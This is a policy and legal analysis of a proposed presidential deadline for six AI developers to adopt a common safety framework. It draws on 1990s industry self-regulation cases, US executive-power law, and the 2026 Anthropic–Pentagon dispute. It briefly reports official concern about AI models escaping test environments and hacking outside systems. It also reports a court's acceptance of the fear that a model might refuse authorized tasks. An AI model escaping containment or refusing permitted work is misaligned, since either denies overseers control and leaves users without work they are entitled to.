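In his State of the Union address on January 23, 1996, Clinton challenged broadcasters to label their programs as film studios did, and he invited media executives to the White House the following month, according to PBS's *White House on TV Violence* (1996). Congress set the deadline in the Telecommunications Act of February 8. The act required new television sets to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block programs by their rating, and gave the industry one year to agree on ratings acceptable to the Federal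 Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator. If the industry failed, the FCC would convene an advisory committee and issue guidelines itself, according to the FCC's *Implementation of Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1998).

The White House mainly helped by keeping the companies together. A senior official told Time that the staff were "constantly on the phone with people, cajoling and reassuring". When the executives met Clinton on February 29, they had only a vague plan, but they promised to have ratings in place by around the turn of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *President Hears TV Executives Commit to Ratings System* called this deadline self-imposed, but it fell about five weeks before the statutory one, which suggests that it wasn't very voluntary. NPR's *Tv Execs W/ Clinton* (Davis, 1996) reported that the executives had to produce a system or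 comply with one from the FCC.

That threat was legally weaker than it sounded. In 2026 the industry's trade associations quoted the congressional report on the Act's final text, which stated that the FCC's guidelines would be recommendations that nobody had to adopt (Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA's *Joint Comments re TV Ratings System and the Oversight Monitoring Board* (2026)). The FCC could have required broadcasters to transmit ratings only for programs that already had them. The associations have an interest in minimizing the FCC's power, but the report they quoted dates from 1996, and the executives' lawyers had presumably read it. The executives may have feared the embarrassment of rejecting an official system more than any legal penalty.

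The television industry delivered its rating system on December 19, 1996. "They are on time," Clinton (1996) said in *Remarks Following a Briefing on the Television Rating System*. But the ratings only showed which age group a program suited, and parents' groups wanted to know whether it contained sex or violence. Clinton declined to take their side, calling ratings a private function. The networks began using the age ratings in January anyway. After months of negotiation with critics, the industry agreed on July 10, 1997 to add labels for violence, sex, coarse language and suggestive dialogue (Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*). The revised system started on October 1. Nine advocacy groups endorsed it, including the American Medical Association and the National PTA, and the FCC approved it in March 1998, although one objector complained that NBC was not following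 it.

The deadline produced a first version on time, but the version critics accepted took another nine months. The FCC had not yet ruled on the ratings in that time, so the industry still had something to lose by ignoring its critics.

Each network rates its own programs, and a monitoring board of up to 24 people handles complaints. The board has up to 18 industry members, five members from outside groups, and a chair who heads one of the three trade associations. It also provides a mild form of peer enforcement. The trade associations say that networks watch each other's ratings and raise doubtful ones with the board, and that some ratings have changed as a result. The board's spot checks, which began in 2020, have led to about two changes a year. The associations see this as a sign of consistent ratings, but the number would also be low if reviewers were reluctant to challenge their colleagues.

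The government has not been able to settle which it is. Congress ordered a review of the ratings' accuracy in 2019, and the FCC's staff reached no firm conclusion in the 90 days they had (TV Tech's *FCC Unsure of TV Content Ratings Accuracy*). In April 2026 the FCC asked for public comment again (FCC, 2026). It cited complaints that programs with mature content carried ratings for young children, and it was particularly concerned with programs about gender identity. By its count, 12 of the board's 16 member organizations were media companies or trade associations they fund. Sixty-eight House members replied that the FCC has no authority to prescribe guidelines for television ratings (Winslow, 2026, *House Dems `Strongly Oppose' FCC Attempts to `Censor' Transgender Content*). The trade associations argue that the FCC's power lapsed on March 13, 1998, when it released its approval, which would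 mean the industry permanently removed the threat by satisfying the regulator once.

### The Apparel Industry Partnership

On August 2, 1996, Clinton met at the White House with clothing and footwear companies, including Nike, Liz Claiborne and L.L. Bean, and with unions and consumer, human rights and religious groups. A year earlier, authorities had found more than 70 people working in virtual slavery behind barbed wire at a garment factory in El Monte, California. The companies agreed to make sure their products came from decent workplaces and to find a way to tell consumers so. Clinton (1996) said in *Remarks Announcing Measures To Improve Working Conditions in the Apparel Industry* that they would report back on their progress "within a maximum of 6 months".

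He announced no penalty for failure. The companies did face pressure from bad publicity and from a bill introduced in Congress that summer that would have made manufacturers and retailers liable for conditions at their contractors' factories (ITCILO's *Apparel Industry Partnership's Agreement*). But nobody had tied the bill to the six-month deadline.

The talks required rivals to discuss wages and working hours, which could expose them to an antitrust case. The group, now called the Apparel Industry Partnership, therefore asked the Justice Department whether it would object. The department replied on October 31 that it would not challenge preliminary talks if antitrust lawyers attended every discussion between direct competitors and the group kept records (Department of Justice, 1996). That was 90 days after the White House meeting, the day the companies' time would have run out under the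 deadline order.

The partnership presented its code on April 14, 1997, more than eight months after the first meeting. The code banned forced labor and, in most countries, employing children under 15. It capped the ordinary working week at 60 hours, including overtime, and required factories to pay the higher of the local minimum wage and the prevailing industry wage. In *Remarks on the Apparel Industry Partnership*, Clinton (1997) praised it as "industry-led and wholly voluntary".

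Agreeing on who would inspect the factories took another year and a half. Official negotiations stalled in the spring of 1998, and nine of the 18 members worked out the final agreement among themselves, according to UMNS's *Partnership agreement falters on wage issue* (1998). They announced it on November 3, after 27 months of negotiation by the International Labor Rights Fund's (1998) count. Two unions and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility refused to sign, objecting mainly that a factory could comply with the code and still pay too little to live on.

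In Multinational Monitor's *Sweating a Labor Rights Deal* (1998), the garment workers' union UNITE also objected that companies would choose and pay their own monitors and that up to 95 percent of a company's factories would go uninspected. The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association, Charter Document* (1998) partly supports that figure. It required outside monitors to inspect at least 30 percent of a company's covered factories during its first two or three years, then normally 10 percent a year, though this could fall to 5 percent. UNITE's figure is therefore the worst case for a single later year.

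The charter was nevertheless stricter than the White House accord. It created the Fair Labor Association, whose board had six industry members, six members from labor and public interest groups, and a chair acceptable to both sides. A company had to choose its monitor from firms the association had accredited, and a firm was ineligible if it earned too much from other work for that company. The monitor sent its findings to both the company and the association. The association then published a report on each company, which gave consumers more information about its audit than the reported terms of the accord would give them about an AI developer's.

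Punishment was the weaker part. The board could suspend a company's certification by simple majority and put the company under special review for 90 days. Expelling it required votes from two thirds of the industry members and two thirds of the other members, so three of the six industry members could block an expulsion. An expelled company would lose the right to advertise its compliance, and the public would be told of the expulsion, but the company could keep selling clothes.

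The association named its first chair in September 1999 (White House, *Anti-Sweatshop Fair Labor Association Names Charles Ruff As Chair*, 1999). In April 2000, three years and eight months after Clinton's summons, the Department of Justice (2000) said it did not currently intend to challenge the code and its monitoring, but reserved the right to sue later.

The association still exists. Its own *Celebrating 25 Years of Fair Labor* reports that it accredited its first company program, Reebok's footwear, in 2004, and that by 2010 its programs reached nearly 5,000 factories a year. These figures don't show how much conditions improved or what companies would have done without the association. The association did tighten its rules. In 2014 it recognized a worker's right to pay that meets basic needs, the issue that had split the partnership 16 years earlier, and in 2019 it required members to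 publish lists of their factories.

### Privacy on commercial websites

In his July 1, 1997 directive on electronic commerce, President Clinton told the Commerce Department and the White House budget office to encourage industry and privacy groups to adopt effective codes of conduct within 12 months. Like the June 2026 order, the directive gave instructions only to officials, so companies were free to ignore the deadline. There were many thousands of these companies, and most took no part in any negotiation.

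In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed more than 1,400 websites and found that only 14 percent of the commercial sites in its main sample gave any notice of what they did with personal information. The commission asked Congress for a law to protect children, which passed that year, but gave the industry more time on everything else. In its 2000 survey, 88 percent of sites posted some kind of privacy disclosure, though that sample left out the least visited sites, so the true rise was probably smaller. Only 20 percent had even partly adopted all four practices the commission wanted: telling visitors what a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data and keeping the data secure.

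The commission then voted three to two to ask for a general online privacy law. Congress did not pass one, and in 2001 a new chairman dropped the request. The industry had tested the government's threat to regulate, though probably without planning to, and the government did not carry it out.

The commission's power to act on broken public promises did not cover sites that had posted no privacy policy, so enforcement fell on the companies that had done the most to regulate themselves. An AI company that signs a detailed framework would take on a similar risk, which a rival could avoid by refusing to sign.

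### Why some deadlines worked better than others

| Case | Deadline and who set it | Backstop | What the industry produced | Who enforced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry codes, 1933 | Congress set a two-year program, with no date for each code | The president could impose a code | Hundreds of codes, many of them controlling prices | Industry code authorities and federal courts | The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935 |
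| Television ratings, 1996 | Congress set one year; the industry promised the White House it would finish sooner | The FCC would issue its own guidelines | Age ratings on time, content labels nine months later | Each network, with a board run mainly by the industry | Still in use in 2026, with disputes about accuracy |
| Clothing factories, 1996 | Clinton set six months for a progress report | None from the president; a bill in Congress | A code after eight months, a monitoring agreement after 27 | Accredited monitors and a board divided equally between industry and its critics | Two unions and a religious group refused to sign; the association survives |
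| Online privacy, 1997 | Clinton set 12 months, for officials | Possible legislation | Many privacy notices, few full protections | Mostly each website; the Federal Trade Commission for broken promises | The commission asked for a general law and did not get one |

The television industry was the most punctual, and it was the only one given both a fixed date and a named consequence for missing it. The clothing companies had neither a named consequence nor a firm date for a finished agreement, and they took far longer. The threatened consequence is the obvious explanation, but the tasks were also very different. A network can put a label in the corner of the screen at little cost, while a shoe company has to send people to factories around the world to find out how its contractors treat their workers.

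In all three of Clinton's cases, the industry did the easiest part first. Television companies produced age ratings but resisted labels for sex and violence. Clothing companies agreed on a code long before they agreed on inspections, and websites posted notices without giving visitors much control over their data. AI companies facing a 90-day deadline would probably also submit common principles on time and leave mutual inspection and penalties for later. A president who wanted peer enforcement would have to require it by day 90 and be willing to reject a framework without it.

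Negotiating outside monitoring slowed the clothing agreement, and such monitoring doesn't explain who met a deadline. But it may explain why the clothing and television schemes later developed differently. The Fair Labor Association, with half its board from outside the industry, moved toward its critics on wages and disclosure. The television board, where the industry holds most of the seats, has kept the basic system of 1997. Public pressure on the two industries also differed, so board seats may not be the cause. Neither body's record shows that it protected workers or children better than a weaker scheme would have.

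The number of participants only partly explains the results. Online privacy involved thousands of companies and achieved the least, which fits the idea that small groups cooperate more easily. But the Apparel Industry Partnership had only 18 members and still needed 27 months, because they included both unions and the companies those unions were criticizing. When half the members finished the agreement on their own, they lost the support of some of the people whose approval would have made it credible. The deadline order names only six companies, none of them a critic of the industry, which should make agreement easier to reach but also make outsiders less likely to trust it.

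Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The backstop can be strong or weak, the monitoring outside or internal, and the participants few or many. That makes eight possible combinations, and at least four of them have no case. Three of the cases also come from an 18-month period under one president, who was promoting voluntary agreements as an alternative to regulation. The sample also favors success, because historians and agencies rarely document White House requests that companies ignored.

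Comparing one industry with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Clinton observed in December 1996 that people had debated television ratings for years without result. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the industry began to organize its own system only as it became clear that the V-chip law would pass. It made its largest concession to critics while the FCC could still reject its work. This is the best evidence in the four cases that a backstop changes what companies do. It also suggests that a president should not withdraw the threat once the companies have signed.

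## Does a president have the legal power to set such a deadline?

Congress set the 1996 television deadline by statute. A president would issue the deadline order alone, so its legality depends on what he does. He could invite the companies to agree by a date, order them to agree, or order federal agencies to act if the companies do not.

A president needs no statutory authority to ask private companies for almost anything, because they may refuse. The dates that followed the White House accord are requests of this kind, although The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the task force as setting a deadline.

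A president needs a statute to order the companies to meet a deadline. If Google ignored a command to reach agreement within 90 days, the government would have to tell a court which law Google had broken, and the executive order alone would not count as one.

The president supervises the executive branch, so he can tell the Commerce Department to start drafting a rule on day 91, but he cannot give an agency a power that Congress never granted it. As of December 2026, no federal agency had general authority to license AI models, so a president would have to base the backstop on powers that Congress created for other purposes.

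The June 2026 order avoids this difficulty because every deadline in it applies to officials. It therefore does not need to name a statute, and its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" as authority.

In practice, companies can find it hard to refuse a government invitation. Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether the government might use the June order's voluntary reviews to impose "soft mandates". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this has already happened, without explicit authority from Congress. It points out that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model in June at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's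 models. Because OpenAI agreed, no court had to decide whether the government could have compelled it to limit the launch. A president can therefore get more through consent than he could legally compel, but only as long as every company agrees.

### Youngstown and the limits of presidential power

The leading case on presidential orders to private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither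 Truman's executive power nor his command of the armed forces allowed him to seize the mills.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts by their relationship to what Congress has done:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
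3. The act conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

The five parts of the deadline order fare differently under this test.

| Part | If the president asks the companies | If the president orders the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | Lawful | Some statutes let officials demand testimory or records, but none makes rivals negotiate |
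| Deadline | Lawful as a target | Congress is silent |
| Framework | Lawful to request | Congress is silent on common safety rules for frontier models |
| Peer enforcement | Lawful to request, though antitrust law limits what the companies may agree to | Probably conflicts in part with antitrust law |
| Backstop | Lawful to announce that he will seek binding rules | Lawful to order agencies to use the powers they have, but not to invent new ones |

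Trump has come close to requesting peer enforcement. On the day of the accord, he told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). As a prediction, this raises no constitutional issue. But an order requiring rivals to punish one another would be legally vulnerable, because Congress has prohibited some agreements among competitors and a president cannot suspend that prohibition by order.

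A government lawyer would prefer to argue about the framework, where Congress has left the president more room. Members have introduced bills on frontier AI, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but a pending bill is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the proposal it defeated in 1947. The lawyer could also argue that AI agents hacking outside systems threaten national security. But Truman argued during a war that soldiers needed steel, and he still lost. Congress's silence is therefore weak support for an order to private companies, and the president would need to find a statute.

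### The major questions doctrine

A broadly worded statute may not be enough to authorize such a deadline. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected the legal basis of Barack Obama's climate rule for power plants. The agency's statute could be read to allow the rule, but the majority wanted clearer authorization for so large a change.

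In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this suspicion to emergency powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The case concerned tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats. The administration relied on the president's power under the act to "regulate … importation". According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that these words do not authorize tariffs in peacetime. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that the decision ended two sets of tariffs.

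Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*). The other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. The case therefore leaves open whether a majority would apply the doctrine to a national security measure. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in a 2025 case that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security, and a White House lawyer defending an AI order would surely quote him.

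The lawyer would have a harder time denying that control of frontier AI is a major question. The Associated Press reported that the companies at the September lunch were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. The six justices who held that the word "regulate" did not authorize tariffs would probably also refuse to read a duty to write AI safety rules into statutes that never mention AI developers.

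### The statutes a White House lawyer would reach for

Four bodies of law offer the most plausible authority for such a deadline. All were in force on December 6, 2026, but the two most useful powers, both in the Defense Production Act, were set to expire five days later.

| Law | Words the president would rely on | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | Power to "require acceptance and performance" of contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" | Expires December 11 |
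| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" | Expires December 11, with a dispute possible about later use |
| IEEPA | Power to "regulate" or "prohibit" dealings in property with a foreign interest | Permanent, but each use needs a declared emergency, renewed every year |
| Export Control Reform Act | Power over the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items | Permanent |
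| Federal Property and Administrative Services Act | "Policies and directives that the President considers necessary" for federal purchasing | Permanent |

#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Section 101 lets the president issue priority orders, which a company must accept and fill before its other orders. Willful refusal is a crime. The government could use this power, for example, to buy a developer's help in testing government systems or early use of a model to defend them.

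The power to place priority orders fits a safety framework badly because it is a power to buy. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for a service it does not perform, and AI developers do not sell inspections of their rivals. The power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" is more promising. Under the same rules, an allocation directive can prohibit a company from using selected items, so the government could make the aggressive argument that the president can reserve computing capacity and release it for training only to developers that meet safety conditions. However, to control a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to civilian supply. The argument would also use a law meant to increase production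 to stop it, which is the kind of reading the major questions doctrine is meant to prevent.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a better fit. It lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether industry can support national defense. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act to require developers to report safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. No court had ruled on whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement.

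A president could revive that plan and require each of the six companies to report its dangerous-capability tests, its security measures and any breach of the framework. This would give the government much of the information needed for peer enforcement. But section 705 restricts disclosure of information that a company asks to keep confidential, so the government would have difficulty passing it on. Demanding the results of a test is easier to justify than demanding that a company run the test or act on the result. The best objection to the plan is that Congress meant section 705 to help administer the Act's other powers, and a permanent reporting system for AI safety is only loosely connected to any of them.

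Presidents have stretched the Act before. Grabow (2026) argues in the Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have made it a general tool of economic intervention under an ever-broader idea of national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, Biden invoked it for clean energy and Trump for minerals and energy production. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the Trump administration turned to it again in October 2026 to increase fuel refining and lower prices. Congress has kept renewing the Act, which helps government lawyers argue that Congress accepts a broad meaning of "national defense". But those programs mostly paid companies to produce more, and companies that want a subsidy seldom sue to challenge the president's power to offer it.

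The Act's history also favors the companies. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the 1950 version had seven powers, including powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, and that Congress let four of the seven expire in 1953. If a president used the remaining powers to take control of an AI company's operations, the company's lawyers could argue that Congress had once granted such a power and then withdrawn it, which would put the order in Jackson's weakest category.

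The Act's expiry date could matter more than any of these arguments. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to September 30, 2026, and a stopgap spending law later moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). That law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on September 2. A separate bill would renew the Act for five years.

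The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions of the act that never expire, including section 708, on voluntary agreements among companies, and the power to review foreign investments. None of these provisions lets the president order an American developer to adopt safety rules.

If Congress misses the date, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they may be able to place orders under existing ones, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained during a lapse in late 2025. Section 705 refers to gathering information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, so the government might claim that this power survives. The companies would answer that the expiry clause covers section 705 along with most of the Act. If a president signed the deadline order on December 7, the companies would have until March 7, 2027.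 A threat based on the Act would have little force on that day unless Congress had renewed it.

#### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA applies when the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then investigate, block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. *Learning Resources* left those powers in place. A president could use them to stop AI developers from serving particular foreign customers or renting computing power to them. Biden's 2023 order used the act more narrowly, telling the Commerce Department to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who train large models on their machines.

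An agreement among six American companies about their own models is different, because the foreign threat that the law requires is hard to identify. The danger that worried officials in Washington in 2026 came largely from American models escaping American test environments. The administration could point to foreign hackers who might steal the weights, but that threat would justify security rules for dealings with foreigners better than common tests for every model.

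The act also denies the president power to restrict imports and exports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. Developers would argue that a model's answers, and perhaps its weights, are protected in the same way. Courts have not settled this, and the argument is stronger for text a model generates than for software that can break into a computer.

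#### Export control law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch its most direct control over a model. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company exports listed software or technology, and "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. A developer may therefore need a license to keep serving foreign customers or to keep foreign engineers working on the controlled technology. The department could attach safety conditions to the license, such as passing an outside test or protecting the weights against theft.

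The government used this power on Anthropic in June, but the power has a major gap. A developer can train a dangerous model in Texas, use American staff and serve only Americans without exporting anything. The law also exists to protect national security and foreign policy by controlling where technology goes. A condition that kept weights away from foreign spies would clearly serve that purpose, but a condition that the company join a group of its competitors and accept their penalties would do so only if the department could show how membership made exports safer.

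#### Federal procurement law

The president can also set conditions on what the government buys, because the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policies that promote an economical and efficient system. A president could direct agencies to buy AI services only from developers that have signed the framework and hired an independent auditor. Companies would accept the rules by contract, and those that objected could decline to sell to the government.

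Courts have disagreed about how far a president's power over federal purchasing extends. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed President Carter to make contractors follow wage and price guidelines, because the guidelines were closely enough connected to the cost of government purchases. Several appeals courts later refused to let President Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, treating the order as public health policy presented as purchasing policy. A safety test for models that agencies will use resembles a sensible purchasing requirement. Rules for a model that a company never sells to the government look more like regulation of the company, and the legal case for them is much weaker.

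Even combined, these laws do not let the president make six companies write a common framework and enforce it on one another. The president can demand information under one law, restrict exports under another and set terms for government customers under a third. An order that asked for the framework and directed agencies to prepare each of these measures separately would be far safer in court than one that commanded the companies to agree.

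### When company executives join a White House committee

The way a president organizes the talks can create a legal problem even if participation is voluntary. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency establishes or uses a group for advice and the group includes outsiders. The group must have a charter, balanced membership and a federal official at its meetings. It must normally announce meetings 15 days ahead, hold them in public and release its papers. It can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, but the closure must be justified.

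The Act does not cover a committee made up entirely of federal officials. That probably exempts the Super Intelligence Force, which is headed by the intelligence director and the Federal Trade Commission chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), but this does not show that the Act applies, because groups of officials often write charters. Meeting company executives does not change the task force's status either. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the appeals court in Washington held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions.

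If executives sat and voted on the ten-person committee that Trump described in September, it could operate as an ordinary advisory committee, like the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose first members Trump named in March 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). It would also need members with points of view other than the executives'. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had violated the Act because all its members came from law enforcement. A committee of six AI executives would be open to the same complaint.

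Giving the committee power to decide, and not just advise, would avoid some of these rules but trigger more burdensome ones. People who exercise significant federal authority must be properly appointed officers. Federal conflict-of-interest law also makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, which would probably prevent Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, from ruling on whether OpenAI may release a model.

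The simplest solution for the deadline order is for the companies to meet without the government and adopt rules for themselves, because they would then be making a private agreement rather than advising the president. The exemption becomes doubtful if the White House sets the agenda, sits in on the drafting and asks for a text it can turn into regulation. But that involvement may be what keeps the talks moving, so the president would have to choose between closer supervision and a simpler legal position. Without the exemption, giving public notice and finding a balanced membership would also use up much of the 90 days.

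### Revoking the order and challenging it in court

A later president could revoke the deadline order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, and so could the president who issued it. Neither would need a vote, hearing or explanation. Revocation would not cancel the companies' agreement with each other or contracts that agencies had already signed. It also would not automatically repeal regulations, because an agency must usually take public comment again and justify the repeal. A president who wanted the backstop to last would have agencies put it in regulations early, though few agencies could finish a regulation in 90 days.

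An order that is easy to revoke is also weaker while it is in force, because a company that dislikes the framework can delay and hope that a new president takes office or the current one reconsiders.

Who could challenge the order depends on its form. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the government caused and that a court can remedy. If the president only asks the companies to agree, hardly anyone can show such an injury. If he commands them to, any of the six can sue at once. They would normally sue the officials who carry out the order, because the main statute on challenges to agency action does not apply to the president. The steel companies likewise sued Sawyer rather than Truman. If the president directs agencies to act after day 90, the companies will usually have to wait to sue until an agency takes final action.

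Some possible measures would be hard to challenge even then. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so challengers are left mainly with constitutional claims and arguments that the department plainly exceeded its powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review of any restriction on an AI model, whatever law the government uses to impose it.

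If one company won in court, the others might still be bound by the order. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot block a policy for people who are not part of the case. If Meta alone sued and won, it could ignore a binding order while its five rivals remained subject to it, at least until they sued too. That would bring back the fear the order was supposed to remove, of being the only company to slow down.

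People who want a stricter framework would have the least recourse. The June order has a standard clause saying it creates no right enforceable against the government, and the deadline order would almost certainly have one too. If day 90 passed with no agreement and the president did nothing, a safety group could not make him carry out his threat. The group might sue for an advisory committee's records, which would at least show who had held up the talks.

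## What pressure can the executive put on a company that refuses or breaks its word?

A company that refuses a president's request breaks no law, but refusing may still hurt it. The federal government buys the company's products, licenses its exports, reviews its mergers and can prosecute it. The company's executives will think of these powers even if the official making the request doesn't mention them.

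Suppose joining a safety framework would cost a company $10 million, and the company is waiting for an export license worth $200 million. If its executives see a 10 percent chance that refusing to join would cost them the license, refusing has an expected cost of $20 million, so they join, even if no official ever thought of linking the two. A request can therefore work as a command without anyone making a threat that a court could examine.

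| Lever | What a company could lose | Part in the 2026 disputes with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Sales to federal agencies | Trump told every agency to stop using Claude |
| Security designation | Work with defense contractors, and its reputation | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| Export licenses | Foreign customers, and the use of its own foreign staff | The Commerce Department required a license for two models |
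| Early access to government work | A place in new programs before its rivals | The first dispute grew out of talks about a new military AI platform |
| Merger review | Time, or the whole deal if the government sues to block it | None |
| Public threat to seek regulation | Freedom from binding rules | None |

New regulation would normally apply to all six companies covered by the deadline order. The other forms of pressure let a president penalize only the company that refused, but singling out a company makes the penalty easier to challenge in court as retaliation.

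### The Pentagon's three-day deadline

The executive branch has already given an AI company a deadline backed by an explicit threat. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove safety restrictions. Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats them as undisputed.

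Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million over two years. In the fall of 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

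On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The contradiction between treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and treating it as essential later counted against the government in court.

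Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies six months to stop and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

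The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael, who would later help lead the Super Intelligence Force, had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in the four-page memo he wrote on March 2.

A safety framework could cause the same conflict. In January Hegseth had ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. A developer whose framework limited how customers use its models might therefore have to choose between the framework and the contract.

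### Two courts disagree

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and Anthropic had to go to a different court for each. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* gives this as part of the reason the rulings differ.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. Lawyers disagreed about whether her order covered the designation under the 2018 law, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

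On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

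The judges disagreed about how much evidence the government needs to act on distrust. Lin looked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found only that Anthropic had publicly argued with the department. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and distrust of the supplier were enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

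On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, although Lin had ruled against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

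### Export controls on two models

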